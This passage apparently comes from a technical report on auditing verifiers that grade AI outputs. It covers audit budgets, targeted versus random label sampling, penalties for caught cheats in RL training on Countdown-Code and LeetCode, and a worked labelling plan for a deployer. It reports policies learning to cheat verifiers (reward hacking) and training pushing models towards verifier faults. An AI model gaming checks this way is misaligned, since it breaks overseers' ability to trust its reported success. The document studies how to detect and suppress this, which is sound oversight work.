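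The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. If every accepted output in a group is a cheat and each receives only the reward for failure, all 16 outputs get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. One variant audited the eight groups with the fewest accepted outputs at each step. In that variant, 46% of late outputs still cheated when cheats found by the audit received only the failure reward, compared with 0.04% when they received the penalty.

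Random audits can also stop cheating if inverse-probability weights enlarge each correction. In Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the team audited each accepted output with probability 0.28 and changed a caught cheat's reward from 1.2 to −5.94. This made the average reward for cheating −0.8, the same as under a full audit. Cheating fell below 1%, but the policies solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with the targeted audits. The full audit came within about two points of the targeted design, which used only 28% as many labels. This suggests that the loss came from the randomness of the large corrections, since their average matched the full audit's.

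The targeted design failed when the budget fell to 10% of accepted outputs. The experiments covered only two environments, small models and 40 training steps, under the assumption that the strong verifier was always right.

Targeted labels cannot measure the cheating rate either. In the first five LeetCode steps, 55% to 63% of them found a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% of labels on groups taken in random order. Weighting can't correct the difference because groups with many accepted outputs often had no chance of being selected.

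A single label can serve both purposes if every output has a known chance of selection. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) proposes this for US tax audits, which must both recover unpaid tax and estimate the national total. Its method favours returns likely to have more unpaid tax while keeping the national estimate unbiased, and lets the agency choose how much precision to give up for revenue. For a verifier, separate samples are simpler and keep the measurement independent of the developers.

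### A complete plan for one deployer

Suppose the deployer expects 100,000 outputs before the next major change, and the verifier will accept about 77,000 of them. The costs are the same as before, and the base error rate is 20%. A budget of $10,000 buys 2,000 labels.

| Part | Labels | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | 250 | The verifier accepts these kinds of wrong output |
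| Outputs matching a known failure pattern | 100 | Each kind is at least this common |
| Random accepted outputs | 1,000 | The wrong share of accepted outputs is below 2.5% |
| Random rejected outputs | 150 | The correct share of rejected outputs is below 25% |
| Reserve for re-auditing | 500 | The wrong share has or has not risen sharply |

The search comes first so that the developers can repair the verifier before anyone measures it. Only probes the verifier accepts need labels, because a rejected probe can't be a false accept. The deployer then writes a rule for recognising each remaining failure type and applies it to fresh outputs, as in the leap-year example.

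The 1,000 accepted outputs should contain about 13 wrong ones. The verifier passes if 16 or fewer are wrong, which shows with 95% confidence that the wrong share is below 2.5%. A verifier with a true wrong share of 1.3% has about an 84% chance of passing. Halving the sample would allow at most six errors and reduce that chance to about 53%. If the full sample contains 13 errors, knowing the wrong share exactly would be worth less than $100, so further labels on accepted outputs would be wasted.

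The 150 rejected outputs should contain about 26 correct ones, which gives a 95% interval of 12% to 24% for the share that are correct. This interval is just low enough to leave rejected outputs unreviewed. Together, the two random samples estimate the false-accept rate to within about 2.6 percentage points and the false-reject rate to within about 1.7.

The deployer uses the reserve when the policy, the users or the verifier changes. It labels 500 new accepted outputs and starts reviewing accepted outputs if 13 or more are wrong. This rule has a 96% chance of catching a rise in the share of wrong outputs to 4%, and less than a 2% chance of a false alarm if the share is still 1.3%. The deployer also reruns the old adversarial probes, which need no new labels. Cieślak and Łubiński found that an improved policy may no longer produce the failures needed to test the verifier.

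**Low-stakes filtering.** Suppose an accepted error costs $1. Reviewing accepted outputs at $5 each would then cost more than it saved, even if all of them were wrong. Rejected correct outputs become the larger cost, at $800 per 1,000 outputs compared with $10 for accepted errors. About 210 labels are enough, with 150 on rejected outputs and 60 on accepted ones. Those 60 have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 5% of accepted outputs. A formal adversarial search is not worth paying for.

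With best-of-N selection, the random sample should come from the answers that the whole selection procedure returns, one per task. In the earlier example of a policy that always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, the wrong share was 9.1% with ten outputs per task. At that share, 300 labels would give an interval of about 6% to 13%, which is enough to show that review is worthwhile. The deployer can use the 700 labels this saves to test smaller values of N. The wrong share is 2.4% with two outputs per task, just low enough to skip review, and 3.4% with three.

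When the verifier will be used for training, adversarial search deserves a larger share of the labels because training will also push the policy towards the verifier's faults. The deployer could use 800 labels on search before training, 150 on random accepted outputs at each of six checkpoints, and 300 on the final policy. Each checkpoint sample has a 95% chance of including any exploit that makes up 2% of accepted outputs. Repairing faults during training requires a stronger automatic checker, such as a fuller test suite. One Countdown-Code run used 1,498 strong labels in 40 steps, which would take three quarters of the budget at $5 each.
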